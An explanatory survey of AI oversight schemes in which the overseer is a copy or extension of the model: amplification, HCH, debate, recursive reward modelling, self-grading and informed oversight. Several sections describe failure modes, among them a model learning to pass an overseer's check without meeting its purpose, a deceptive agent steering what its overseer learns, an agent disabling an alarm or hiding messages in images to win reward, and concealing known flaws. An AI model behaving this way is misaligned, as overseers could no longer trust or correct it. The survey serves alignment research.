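# Overseeing an AI model with a copy or extension of itself

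## Background: oversight, amplification and copies of a model

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it does, so that its developer can reward good actions in training or catch bad ones in use. Several proposals for overseeing systems more capable than their human supervisors build the overseer partly from the system itself. The overseer may be a second copy of the system, a group of copies working with a person, or an added component that reads the system's internal state.

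Suppose a language model rewrites the part of a company's software that checks logins. The change touches forty files, and the engineer who has to approve it cannot follow it in the time she has. She opens a second session of the same model, gives it the change and asks whether anything is wrong. The second session will probably understand the change, since it has the same abilities the first session used to write it. It will probably also overlook the same things. If the model has learned a wrong rule about when a login token expires, the first session wrote the code by that rule and the second will check the code by it. A copy's usefulness as an overseer therefore depends on how well it understands the original's work and how many of the original's errors it misses.

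Companies already use AI models to review machine-written code. At OpenAI, a model reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) because, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the volume of machine-written code soon exceeds what humans can oversee thoroughly. The reviewer and the generator are part of the same Codex model, as Trębacz (2025) explained in a presentation with the same title. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that its code per engineer had grown 200% in a year. It now uses a team of agents to review nearly every pull request.

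*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence on the engineer's question. In the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote programs for 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewing model then read each problem and draft and submitted a final program, without being able to run the code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, the share that passed hidden tests rose from 71.6% to 84.5%, as the review repaired 21 of 33 failing drafts and broke 6 working ones. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own drafts, the share stayed at 91.4%, with 3 of 10 failing drafts repaired and 3 working ones broken. Review by a copy can therefore fix many of the original's mistakes, but it may also bring no overall improvement. Ten failures are too few to conclude that Claude is worse at reviewing itself. The experiment also didn't test whether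 a model would do as well by solving the problem again without seeing the draft, so part of GPT-5.5's gain may come from having a second attempt.

### Weights, activations, context and instances

The second session uses the same weights as the first unless someone has trained the model further in between, but its context and activations can differ. The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets, and they hold what the model has learned. The *context* is the text in front of the model in one session, including its instructions, the files it has opened and whatever it has written so far. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the weights and the context before it produces each next piece of text.

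An *instance* of a model is one running session, with its own context and activations. The literature often calls the overseen model M. A *copy* of M is another instance with the same weights. An *extension* of M is an overseer that adds something to M, such as more computing time, a human, further training or a component that reads activations.

Two instances with the same weights and the same context compute practically the same activations, but different contexts can make their activations differ a great deal. Suppose the first instance, while working on the login code, opened a log file showing that half the tests had never run. The second instance doesn't have that information unless someone passes it the transcript. Some review tools leave the transcript out by design. Kleene, a tool used at GA technologies and described in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026),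 starts its reviewing agents without the conversation history of the agent that launches them. A copy of M started this way has everything M learned in training, but it has what M found during the task only where that shows in the code.

### Rewarding in training and monitoring in use

An overseer's verdicts can be used to train M or to monitor it. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts M's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. If the overseer regularly gives high scores to code with a certain flaw, training pushes M toward writing code with that flaw. When M is in use, the overseer acts as a monitor that can block a change or call in a person, but its verdicts don't change the weights. A monitor that regularly misses a certain flaw lets it through but doesn't teach M to produce it more often.

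Developers have a reason to keep monitoring separate from training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan for highly capable systems, warns that using a monitor as a training signal could lead the system to hide bad behaviour rather than give it up. Trębacz and colleagues class OpenAI's code reviewer as a monitor of outputs, one of several checks; others monitor the model's written reasoning or its activations. Anthropic's reviewing agents cannot approve a change, and a person makes that decision instead.

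### Amplification and distillation

In the simplest arrangement, one copy reads the whole change. The engineer might get further by dividing the work among many copies and combining their findings herself. This is an example of *amplification*, which means making a stronger reasoner by letting a human, or a stand-in for one, consult one or many instances of a model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification as a way to train models on tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network, where no person can demonstrate the right answer or reliably score a proposed one.

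1. A person receives a question and picks a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. An instance of M answers the smaller question. The person may ask several more, and a separate instance answers each.
3. The person reads the answers and composes an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts M so that it gives the person's final answer straight away, with no person and no smaller questions in between. This step is *distillation*: it packs the result of a slow joint effort into one fast model.
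5. The person starts again with the new M.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to model M. One can treat this procedure as a single reasoner that is slower than M and, if all goes well, better. *Iterated amplification* alternates this procedure with training a new model to imitate it. It starts from an untrained model M₀, trains M₁ to imitate Amp(M₀), then trains M₂ to imitate Amp(M₁), and so on.

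A small question like those Christiano and colleagues used shows how this makes progress. Take the numbers 1 to 5 and a rule that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. If you start at 1 and apply the rule four times, where do you end up? The person can look up what the rule does to a single number, but has the patience for only two pieces of work per question.

In the first round, M₀ answers at random, so the person works out two-step questions alone. Starting from 1, the first step leads to 3 and the second to 5, so the answer is 5. After training on enough of these examples, M₁ answers two-step questions directly. In the second round, the person splits the four-step question in two. They ask one instance of M₁ where two steps from 1 lead, and it answers 5. They ask another instance where two steps from 5 lead, and it answers 4, which is the person's final answer. M₂ then learns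 to answer four-step questions directly. A third round would reach eight steps, with the person still asking two questions.

The actual experiments covered five toy tasks, including this one with 64 numbers and up to 63 applications of the rule. The rounds ran together into one continuous training process, and a hand-written program replaced the human. Christiano and colleagues found that models trained this way learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. The program split questions only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. These results are decent evidence that the loop can work without an answer key. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems into useful parts.

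The toy tasks also show how errors propagate. One wrong two-step answer makes the four-step answer wrong, and if M₁ has learned that wrong two-step answer, M₂ will learn the resulting wrong four-step answer. In the experiments, Amp(M) scored slightly lower on questions of a given depth than M scored on questions one level shallower, because Amp(M) needed several of M's answers to be right at once.

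Real questions require judgement as well as arithmetic. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, a person might ask some instances how well each design serves different groups of riders, others what each would cost, and others what could go wrong. The person must then decide how much disruption during construction is worth how much convenience afterwards. No external score exists for that decision, and the standard of a good answer lies only in how the person combines the parts, so Christiano and colleagues keep a human in the procedure. The instances need not work together efficiently, since M can learn from them even if ten together do only 10% better than one alone.

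Amp(M) can also act as an overseer. To review the login change, the engineer asks one instance of M to list every route by which a request can reach customer accounts, a second to determine whether each route checks the token, and a third to try to build a request that gets past the check. Her final verdict is the verdict of Amp(M), and a developer can use it to reward M or to stop the change.

### HCH, the limit of the process

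If the imitation were perfect and the rounds never stopped, M would reach a point where it answered exactly as Amp(M) does (M = Amp(M)) and further training changed nothing. Christiano named this point *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH". The name contains itself because the process is recursive. A person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of which answers as that person would with the help of further assistants, without end.

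The imagined team grows fast. If the person consults two instances per question, M₁ stands in for one person working alone, M₂ for three people, M₃ for seven and Mₙ for 2ⁿ − 1. Hubinger describes the limit as a massive tree of humans consulting each other.

No one can build HCH because, as Hubinger points out, reaching it would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. It is useful as a target to reason about. Whether it is a good target depends on the people in the tree and the instructions they follow, since some of them might pursue a bad policy by accident or on purpose. It also depends on whether people can split every important problem into parts. Some problems may be solvable only by a flash of insight, and if a tree of people cannot reproduce that, adding more people will not help. Any M that a developer actually has is a rough imitation of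 the tree, so the Amp(M) that oversees it is one real person consulting a set of rough imitations.

### Amplified oversight, and why the overseer comes from the model

Google DeepMind uses the name *amplified oversight* for a family of methods that includes amplification and also debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the aim by a comparison. A human should be able to give feedback on a single input and output of a superhuman system, and the feedback should be as good as the same person would give under two ideal conditions:

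1. the person "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output";
2. the person could think without limit about what the right verdict is.

These are separate demands. The engineer could know every reason behind the forty-file change and still need a year to weigh them. Informed oversight means that the overseer can work out everything the model knows about how good its action is. The aim here is a modest version of this, because it takes one output at a time. DeepMind's researchers also intend it only to fix flaws in what training rewards. They do not count on it to deal with a model that picks up an unintended goal and pursues it only in situations unlike those it met in training.

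Their example is a model that writes legal contracts thousands of pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check even one. A second model trained to find flaws can point to a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. Anthropic reports a similar case in which its own reviewing agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. The account comes from a product announcement, but it fits the argument because the fault was easy to miss and obvious once pointed out. A person can check a flaw that the reviewer reports, but when it reports none, the person has to trust that there were none to find.

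Oversight therefore depends on the reviewer being good enough to find the flaw, which is the main reason for making the reviewer out of M. By assumption, M acts for reasons that humans would not understand unaided, and an older or smaller model may not understand them either. Xiang and colleagues' experiment suggests what can happen with a weaker reviewer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the drafts of Claude Opus 4.7, which had done much better on the same problems, the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewer repaired 3 drafts and broke 13 that had worked. It could rewrite the code, whereas a reviewer that could only comment would have raised false alarms instead. A rival company may have a model of similar strength, but a developer cannot plan on having access to it. A developer whose best model is M has nothing else as capable, and the only candidates for something stronger are M with more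 time, M with a person, or many copies of M together.

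## What the overseer shares with the model in each proposal

M with more time, M with a person and many copies of M are different overseers, because each has a different amount in common with the M that acted. An overseer can share five things with M:

1. its *weights*;
2. its *activations* while it acted;
3. its *context*;
4. its *training history*, meaning the data and the successive updates that produced the weights;
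5. its *training objective*, meaning whatever training rewarded. A model can end up pursuing something else, so two models with the same objective need not have the same goals.

An overseer with the same weights as the model also shares its training history, and if it has the same context, its activations are practically the same too. The objective depends less on the weights, since a developer can reward one set of weights for writing code in half its sessions and for finding bugs in the other half. Models with different weights can also share part of their training history, as last month's version of M and today's do.

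An overseer that is a copy of M and reads M's whole transcript computes nearly the same activations as M did, but has no better access to them than M had. The overseer can instead be a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, which takes M's activations as input and does none of M's reasoning.

### Six kinds of overseer

If the engineer asks the session that wrote the login change whether anything is wrong with the change, her overseer is the same instance, reviewing its last action. It shares all five things with M unless her software has trimmed the context since. If she opens a new session instead, her overseer is a fresh copy with M's weights, history and objective, but only the context she passes on.

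With Amp(M), the engineer consults many copies of M and combines their answers. Each copy sees only its own question, so possibly no copy sees the full context. The engineer sees the answers and some of the code, and none of her own judgement comes from M's weights.

A developer can also use an earlier checkpoint, a version of M saved during training. It shares M's history up to that point, and its weights differ by whatever training came afterwards. A fine-tuned copy starts from M's weights and then trains on another task, usually judging. *MENLO* (2025), which studies how native-sounding a model's answers are in 47 languages, used an overseer of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a grader that was itself a version of Qwen3-4B they had trained to compare answers. For each prompt the model wrote eight answers, the grader compared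 them in pairs, and each answer's average score became its reward. The researchers left local factual accuracy out of this training because it was still difficult for their graders to judge. *Critique-RL* (2025) also trains a separate model to criticise, instead of teaching one model to criticise itself.

The last kind is a component that reads M's activations, such as a probe or the trained reporter in the *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposal. It has its own training objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, probes trained on human labels work well where humans can supply the labels, but no one knows how well they work on questions too difficult for humans.

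### Hard cases

Shared context matters more than shared weights for facts that M found during the task. A copy of M that has not seen the transcript has no information about the log file M opened, which showed that half the tests had never run. A rival company's model could get this information from the transcript, although it shares no weights with M. Shared weights matter more for a skill or a wrong rule that M acquired in training, such as the rule about token expiry.

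How much a missing transcript matters also depends on the task. If M answers a short question without tools or written reasoning, the transcript is just the question and the answer, so a copy that sees both misses nothing. If M works for six hours and hands over forty files, the files may leave out most of what it found along the way.

Models from two companies share no weights or activations. Their training histories overlap because companies draw on much of the same public text, but outsiders rarely know by how much. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading answers against a rubric (a list of criteria), Google's Gemini 3 Flash supplied the rewards for training a small Qwen model. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. To check whether the gain depended on Gemini, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini grade fresh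 answers from the model as it was before training and halfway through. These grades also suggested improvement, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because both the answers and the grader had changed. Even a clear result would not have shown what Gemini and GPT have in common. *Rubricon* (2026) used one outside grader, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both to train a Qwen model and to test it afterwards. The test used criteria written by experts, but any error in how Gemini applies criteria could have affected both stages.

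One company's model can also learn from another's verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains small Qwen3 models to predict OpenAI's GPT-4o's verdicts on whether an answer meets a criterion. If one of these judges oversaw GPT-4o, they would share no weights, but the judge would have been trained partly on GPT-4o's verdicts. It therefore makes sense to treat shared history as a matter of degree, even where weights are simply the same or different.

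The same experiments compare three ways of getting a verdict from a judge: having it write yes or no, measuring the probability it gives to each word, and training a probe on its activations while it evaluates another model's answer. The probe gives no access to the answering model's computation, so using one does not by itself mean that the overseer shares activations with M.

*GenRM-Flow* (2026) uses a video generator as its own grader. The method first trains the generator on pairs of videos, one of which is preferred, and then scores a video with a formula based on how well the trained generator predicts it. The grader is a copy of M by the definition used here, since it has the same weights, but it doesn't answer a question or make a separate judgment about the video.

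### Hubinger's amplification schemes

Hubinger starts from imitative amplification, in which M learns to imitate Amp(M). Because imitation alone doesn't check what M has become, he adds *intermittent oversight*. Whenever the developer replaces the version of M inside Amp(M) with a newer one, Amp(M) examines M for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. It uses transparency tools (used to inspect what a network represents or computes) and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour).

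This overseer has an earlier version of M's weights and nearly all of its history. It also has access to M's activations through the transparency tools, so the scheme depends on far more than an ordinary conversation with a copy. It is less clear whether the overseer shares M's context, since Hubinger's definition of Amp(M) includes no record of M's other sessions. The overseer may not need that record to ask what M might do in general, but to judge a particular action, the person would have to get the context from somewhere else.

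Because the check happens at every replacement, the overseer is at least as strong as any version of Amp(M) that M has learned to imitate. M can still become stronger than its overseer by finding a more compact way to do what Amp(M) does. Hubinger thinks M must do this for the method to compete with other ways of training. Successful distillation can therefore widen the gap in strength between M and its overseer.

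In *relaxed adversarial training*, M learns to match the answers of its overseer, Amp(M), and to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it. This makes M more likely to pass the overseer's check, but M may learn to pass without meeting the condition the check is for, while its internals become harder to read. Since Amp(M) contains M, training M on the overseer's verdict also changes later overseers.

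*Approval-based amplification* drops imitation and trains M to give answers that Amp(M) approves of. The person deciding whether to approve gets advice from an earlier version of M, which was trained to win the approval of a person advised by a still earlier version. The adviser and the model under review therefore share most of their weights and the same objective, which is to win the approval of the person the adviser is supposed to help.

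Hubinger sees a potential benefit in this, because people often recognise a good idea that they could not have produced, so M might offer arguments that no human in the tree would think of. But M might also offer convincing arguments that are wrong. Developers will notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but if the ideas take years to fail, the system will look better than it is. The limit of this process is also harder to analyse than HCH, because the tree contains both people and models that seek approval. Hubinger mentions that the person could recover HCH by scoring an answer by its distance from what they would have done before seeing it, but this gives up the chance to approve of a better idea than their own.

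Hubinger notes that M can take the human's place in Amp(M), either a fixed fraction of the time or more often when it is confident than when it is uncertain. He considers the resulting procedure effectively the same, and the answers should indeed change little if M imitates the person well. The substitution matters more for oversight, because the whole overseer runs on M's weights whenever M stands in. If M's confidence determines when that happens, the person will tend to be absent on questions where M is confidently wrong.

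In another of Hubinger's schemes, the overseer and the model it oversees have different weights. The overseen model, an agent called π, learns to act in some environment and to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it. Meanwhile, M learns to tell the human whatever the human needs to predict π's actions, and the overseer learns about π by making these predictions. At the end, the developer discards π and uses only M. Hubinger worries that a capable and deceptive π could choose its actions to influence what M learns.

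### Debate between two copies

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which the opponent of a model supplies the criticism that a human judge could not have produced alone:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human reads the exchange and decides who gave the most useful true information.
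5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. Instead, the debaters are supposed to pick out the one line of argument that decides the question.

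Irving and colleagues use the same weights for both debaters mainly because the game needs opponents of similar strength. If one were much stronger, it might tell lies that the other could not refute. Amplification, by contrast, uses M for its ability. The rewards also differ, since a debater gains nothing by agreeing with an answer that it could successfully attack.

The theory behind debate comes from the study of computational complexity. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after an answer x and an objection y, with 1 meaning that the judge accepts the answer. The first debater can win a two-step debate if

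∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some answer x satisfies the judge whatever objection y follows. Longer debates add further alternating moves. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debates of polynomial length let a judge who can only make quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer the result as an analogy, since no real model plays perfectly. The phrase "whatever objection follows" assumes an opponent who can find every objection. If the opponent is a copy of M, the debate covers only the objections that M can find.

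Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. Both players saw the image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The honest player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. But the experimenters had told the honest player which digit was correct, and both players were search programs that could try out moves against the judge. The result supports the view that an opponent who knows the answer helps a weaker judge, though the experiment didn't test whether a copy of a mistaken model can be that opponent.

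For debate, Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater the other's activations from earlier turns. This would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though it might still be hard to refute before the judge. Training would treat those activations as fixed inputs, so that a debater would not learn to change its activations to influence its opponent. In Hubinger's version, debaters use transparency tools on each other and can win by showing the judge evidence of dangerous reasoning.

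*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* credits another variation, *cross-examination*, to Barnes and Christiano. A debater can erase its opponent's memory of the current debate and ask whether some proposition is true, and the answer counts in the main debate. This catches an opponent that asserts a claim in one line of argument and denies it in another. It works because the opponent keeps the same weights but loses the transcript, so its answer can sometimes be better evidence than one given with the transcript.

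Irving and colleagues also consider using separate agents at every step, each with its own reward. An agent at step seven would then have no reason to defend a lie told at step two, even if both agents had the same weights. But the judge would have to score individual statements, which may be much harder than deciding who won the debate.

A simpler arrangement is *consultancy*, in which one model defends its answer and a weaker judge questions it. The judge questions the same instance that gave the answer, and no copy argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

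In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), debate improved judgements when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but brought little benefit otherwise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes a problem that sharing weights does not remove. A debater can break a claim into many smaller ones, one of which is false, without either debater knowing which. The honest side can then only guess where the error is. A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), describes two equally capable debaters with either a human or a weaker model as judge. A model judge adds another set of weights to account for.

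### Recursive reward modelling

In *reward modelling*, people score a model's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the first model is trained to get high predicted scores. This fails when people cannot judge the behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using models trained this way on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones. The first agent, A₁, learns from unaided human feedback. Each agent then helps people evaluate the next, so A₁ helps them evaluate A₂, and A₂ helps them evaluate A₃.

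In one example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. A person would need days to read and score each attempt. Helper agents can summarise the plot, check the grammar or describe how the characters develop, each of which is easier than writing the book. A helper's task therefore differs from that of the agent under review, even if both have the same weights.

In recursive reward modelling, the overseer may share almost everything with M or very little. Leike and colleagues first describe a sequence of separate agents, then allow them to share weights or even to be copies of one agent. Hubinger reads the method as a form of amplification with one model at successive stages, but notes that completely different models would also fit. Aₖ₋₁ might help by interpreting Aₖ's internals, but the method does not require this access to activations.

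The person must divide the evaluation so that the parts cover everything that matters. If no helper examines whether the novel's ending makes sense, training may push the ending in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a division and another could look for omissions. If the two are copies, the second may miss what the first left out. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether small mistakes by Aₖ₋₁ grow into larger mistakes in Aₖ. This matters more as the process continues, because the person relies on the helpers for more of each evaluation.

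### Models that grade themselves in training

*Human-AI Complementarity* lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the methods that researchers had proposed but not yet tested on realistic tasks. Meanwhile, many training methods have a model grade its own outputs, with no human involved in the individual grades.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a simple version called *self-rewarding*, in which the model answers a prompt and then scores its own answer from 0 to 5 against a rubric. Training on the scored examples draws the model toward what it rates highly. In *self-refinement*, the model gets its draft back with instructions to review it carefully and improve it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes SSR-Zero, a similar method for translation in which one pretrained model alternates between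 translating and judging translations, and its judgements become rewards.

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains one set of weights to both write research reports and evaluate them, on the argument that both jobs require understanding the question and weighing evidence. The writer earns a reward for report quality, and the evaluator earns one for choosing criteria that lead the writer to reach consistent conclusions. Consistency is a weak test of truth, since a model can reach the same wrong conclusion every time. Both rewards update the same weights, so training the writer also changes the evaluator.

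Other methods give the model only part of the grading. In *EvoLM* (2026), a single model learns to write both answers and the rubrics for scoring them, while a judge with fixed weights applies the rubrics. The reward for a rubric is s(a⁺) − s(a⁻), the judge's score for the better of two of the model's own answers minus its score for the worse. *EvoLM* justifies this split by arguing that a small judge can score reliably against concrete criteria that it could not have worked out itself. By the same reasoning, the judge is unlikely to notice a criterion that the model left out. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has the model in training do the research behind the criteria for its own later training.

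The table compares these arrangements. Its entries describe the machine part of each overseer; a human shares only the context that someone shows them.

| Proposal or practice | Weights | Activations | Context | Training history | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Earlier version of M | Readable with transparency tools | Whatever the human's questions contain | Nearly all | Same: imitate Amp(M) |
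| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Same or slightly earlier | Readable if the check includes internals | Whatever the human's questions contain | All or nearly all | Same: imitate Amp(M) and pass its check |
| Approval-based amplification | Earlier version of M | Readable if the check includes internals | M's answer and the human's questions | Nearly all | Same: win the human's approval |
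| Amplification alongside a separate agent π | Different | Readable with transparency tools | π's actions and environment | Separate, but M learns to predict π | Different |
| Debate between copies | Same for both debaters | Readable only in some variants | Question and debate so far; erased in cross-examination | Same | Same game, opposed rewards |
| Recursive reward modelling | Same, earlier or different | Readable if the helper interprets internals | The result under review | From little to all | Help evaluate a different, easier task |
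| Self-rewarding | Same | Computed afresh | Prompt, answer and rubric | Same | Same: produce what M rates highly |
| Joint report writer and evaluator | Same | Computed afresh | Question and reports | Same | Separate rewards acting on shared weights |
| Fine-tuned grader, as in *MENLO* | Same starting point, then different | None | Prompt and pairs of answers | Shared up to the fine-tuning | Different: compare answers |
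| Another company's grader, as in *Autorubric* | Different | None | Prompt, answer and rubric | Unknown overlap | Different |

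## Why the overseer must know what the model knows

A fresh copy of M, a newer version of M and a rival company's model may all be able to follow the forty-file login change. Christiano argues that, for informed oversight, an overseer whose verdicts train M must also know everything M knows about how good the change is. This is hard to achieve even when the overseer is more intelligent than M, and that difficulty is the main theoretical reason for giving an overseer M's weights or access to M's activations.

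### The painting and the computer system

In one of Christiano's examples, a developer wants a model to paint original pictures, and an overseer scores each one. A picture can look original but closely imitate a painting the overseer has never seen. The overseer can't tell from the picture alone, because originality depends on how the model produced it. If the model looked up other artists' work, the overseer can check the record. If the model memorised a painting during training, the only trace is in its weights, and Christiano thinks developers would need new techniques to make that information available to the overseer. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* uses a written version of the example, in which a model writes a critical essay from the books in a library and must not plagiarise them.

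Christiano's other case is an agent that defends a computer system. Its overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network, but bits that let an attacker in may look like ordinary traffic. The developer rewards the agent whenever nobody appears to have broken in, so training favours any action that leads the overseer to conclude there was no break-in, including disabling the alarm as well as stopping attackers. Christiano adds that an agent meant to acquire resources for its owner could earn its reward by convincing the owner that the resources exist.

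The argument that covers both cases has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The overseer scores each action by how good it expects the action to be.
2. Training leads M to choose the action with the highest score.
3. M has information about its actions that the overseer lacks, and the overseer would sometimes rank the actions differently if it had that information.
4. Therefore M will sometimes choose an action that is worse, on M's own information, than another it could have taken.

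Suppose M can submit either a rewrite of the login code or a small patch. The rewrite is worth 10 if it is sound and 10 − 100 = −90 if it hides a flaw, while the patch is worth 8 for certain. The overseer puts the chance of a flaw in the rewrite at 1%, so it scores the rewrite at 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9. Given the information M has, the chance is 90%, so the rewrite's expected value is 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −80.

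| Action | Overseer's score | Expected value on M's information |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 9 | −80 |
| Patch | 8 | 8 |

The rewrite earns the higher reward, so training pushes M toward it. A little more knowledge would have prevented this, because the overseer scores the rewrite below the patch if it thinks the chance of a flaw is above 2%.

Perhaps ten of every thousand rewrites that look like this one hide a flaw, in which case the overseer's 1% estimate is right for a rewrite picked at random. But if the flawed rewrites look slightly tidier and score 9.1, training will favour them over the sound ones, and 1% will be far too low for the rewrites M submits.

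This can happen without M intending any harm. Training has adjusted M's weights until they produce high-scoring actions, and M has picked up a lot of information about the world in the process. Premise 2 is an idealisation, since no trained model always finds the highest-scoring action, and the premise covers only situations like those in training. But it gets closer to the truth as M gets better at its task.

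Premise 1 fails if M learns by imitation instead of reward, as in Hubinger's imitative amplification, because then no one scores M's actions. Christiano says that informed oversight is still necessary in that setting, to make sure that M has not become dangerous while learning to imitate well. The developer has to examine M itself, and the examiner needs to know what M knows.

### Why greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem

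Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives several examples in which the overseer is smarter than the model but still cannot score its work. In one, the model solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits only some of the squares. The overseer wants squares that belong to a complete solution. It can also solve the puzzle, perhaps faster, but most of the solutions it finds will not contain the submitted squares, so it cannot tell whether they lead to a solution. The model knows they do because it has already filled in the rest.

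Another example uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The model takes a string of digits, puts 111 in front of it, applies the function and submits the result. An overseer that wants to reward only results made this way cannot check them by working backwards. The model has the input because it did the computation, but even an overseer with ten times its ability could not recover that input from the result.

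Arbital states that for the reward to work, the overseer's score must be an *efficient* estimate relative to the model, which means that the model's information gives no way to improve on it. The action with the highest score is then also the best one as far as the model can tell. The overseer's score of 9 for the rewrite is not efficient, because M's information shows that it is 89 too high. An efficient score can still be wrong, as long as nothing M knows reveals the error.

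The model could supply what the overseer is missing by explaining its action. In the Sudoku case, it has an incentive to show the completed grid because doing so raises its score. For some faults, it has no such incentive. Suppose the developer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The model can prove that a picture contains a message by showing how to decode it, but according to a comment on the Arbital entry, there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The overseer therefore needs the model to reveal any message, even though doing so would lower the model's reward.

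A developer might therefore add a separate bonus for how much the overseer learns from the model's explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, attributes a version of this idea to Christiano and finds a problem with it. When a good explanation lowers the overseer's opinion of an action, it raises the bonus but lowers the score, and this conflict affects which action the model takes.

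In the login example, the effect is so bad that no bonus, whatever its size, makes M choose the patch. M earns 9 if it submits the rewrite and says nothing, and −80 plus the bonus if it submits the rewrite and reveals what it knows about the flaw. It will therefore reveal the flaw only if the bonus is above 89. But with a bonus of 90, M earns 10 for submitting a bad rewrite and revealing the flaw, against 8 for the patch, where there is nothing to reveal. With a smaller bonus, it submits the rewrite and keeps quiet, because 9 is still more than the 8 it would earn for the patch.

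*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* addresses the problem by changing the reward so that the model always prefers a permitted action to one known to be forbidden. This could deter plagiarism that the overseer has some way to recognise, but it is harder to forbid an action whose fault only the model can recognise.

### Rejecting whatever the overseer cannot understand

Computer scientist Wei Dai asked why an overseer could not give a low score to any action whose rationale it does not understand. This would limit the model to actions the overseer can understand, but amplification could later make both more capable. The model could also attach an explanation to help the overseer see why an action is good.

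With this rule the overseer would give the rewrite a score of, say, 0, and M would submit the patch. But the overseer would also give 0 to a sound rewrite that it couldn't follow. Christiano concentrates on this problem in his reply. If an action works in practice but it is very hard to discover why, an overseer that insists on understanding will never allow it. A more capable overseer might eventually understand the action, but by then the model will have found more sophisticated ones that are even harder to understand. In an interview, he described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that no one can follow. The developer can either approve the design without understanding it or turn it down and give up much of what the AI could do.

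Dai suggested that the overseer might approve such an action based on its track record, without knowing why it works. Christiano answered that this brings back the original difficulty, because the model may know that the action only looked successful, for example because the agent defending the computer system had disabled the alarm. He also doubted that the rule "only accept actions that we understand" is clear enough to apply. The overseer understands some consequences of every action and misses many others, and the rule leaves open how much understanding is enough.

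Dai then proposed that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. Christiano replied that an overseer usually understands why a sophisticated decision is good if it worked the decision out itself, but lacks that understanding when the decision comes from outside. An overseer can also find a sophisticated decision without understanding it, through a lucky guess or a powerful search that tries huge numbers of actions until one scores well. Christiano considers powerful searches dangerous for the same reason as powerful models.

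A model can also know something because of a complicated regularity spread over its training data, which no explanation attached to an action could fully convey to the overseer. Dai guessed that the overseer is at a disadvantage because training has built the lessons of all past examples into the model, while the overseer judges each action from a fixed state of knowledge. He asked whether access to the same data would fix this. Christiano thought that such access was a reason to believe informed oversight is possible. But nothing guarantees that the overseer can learn as much from the data as the model did in training.

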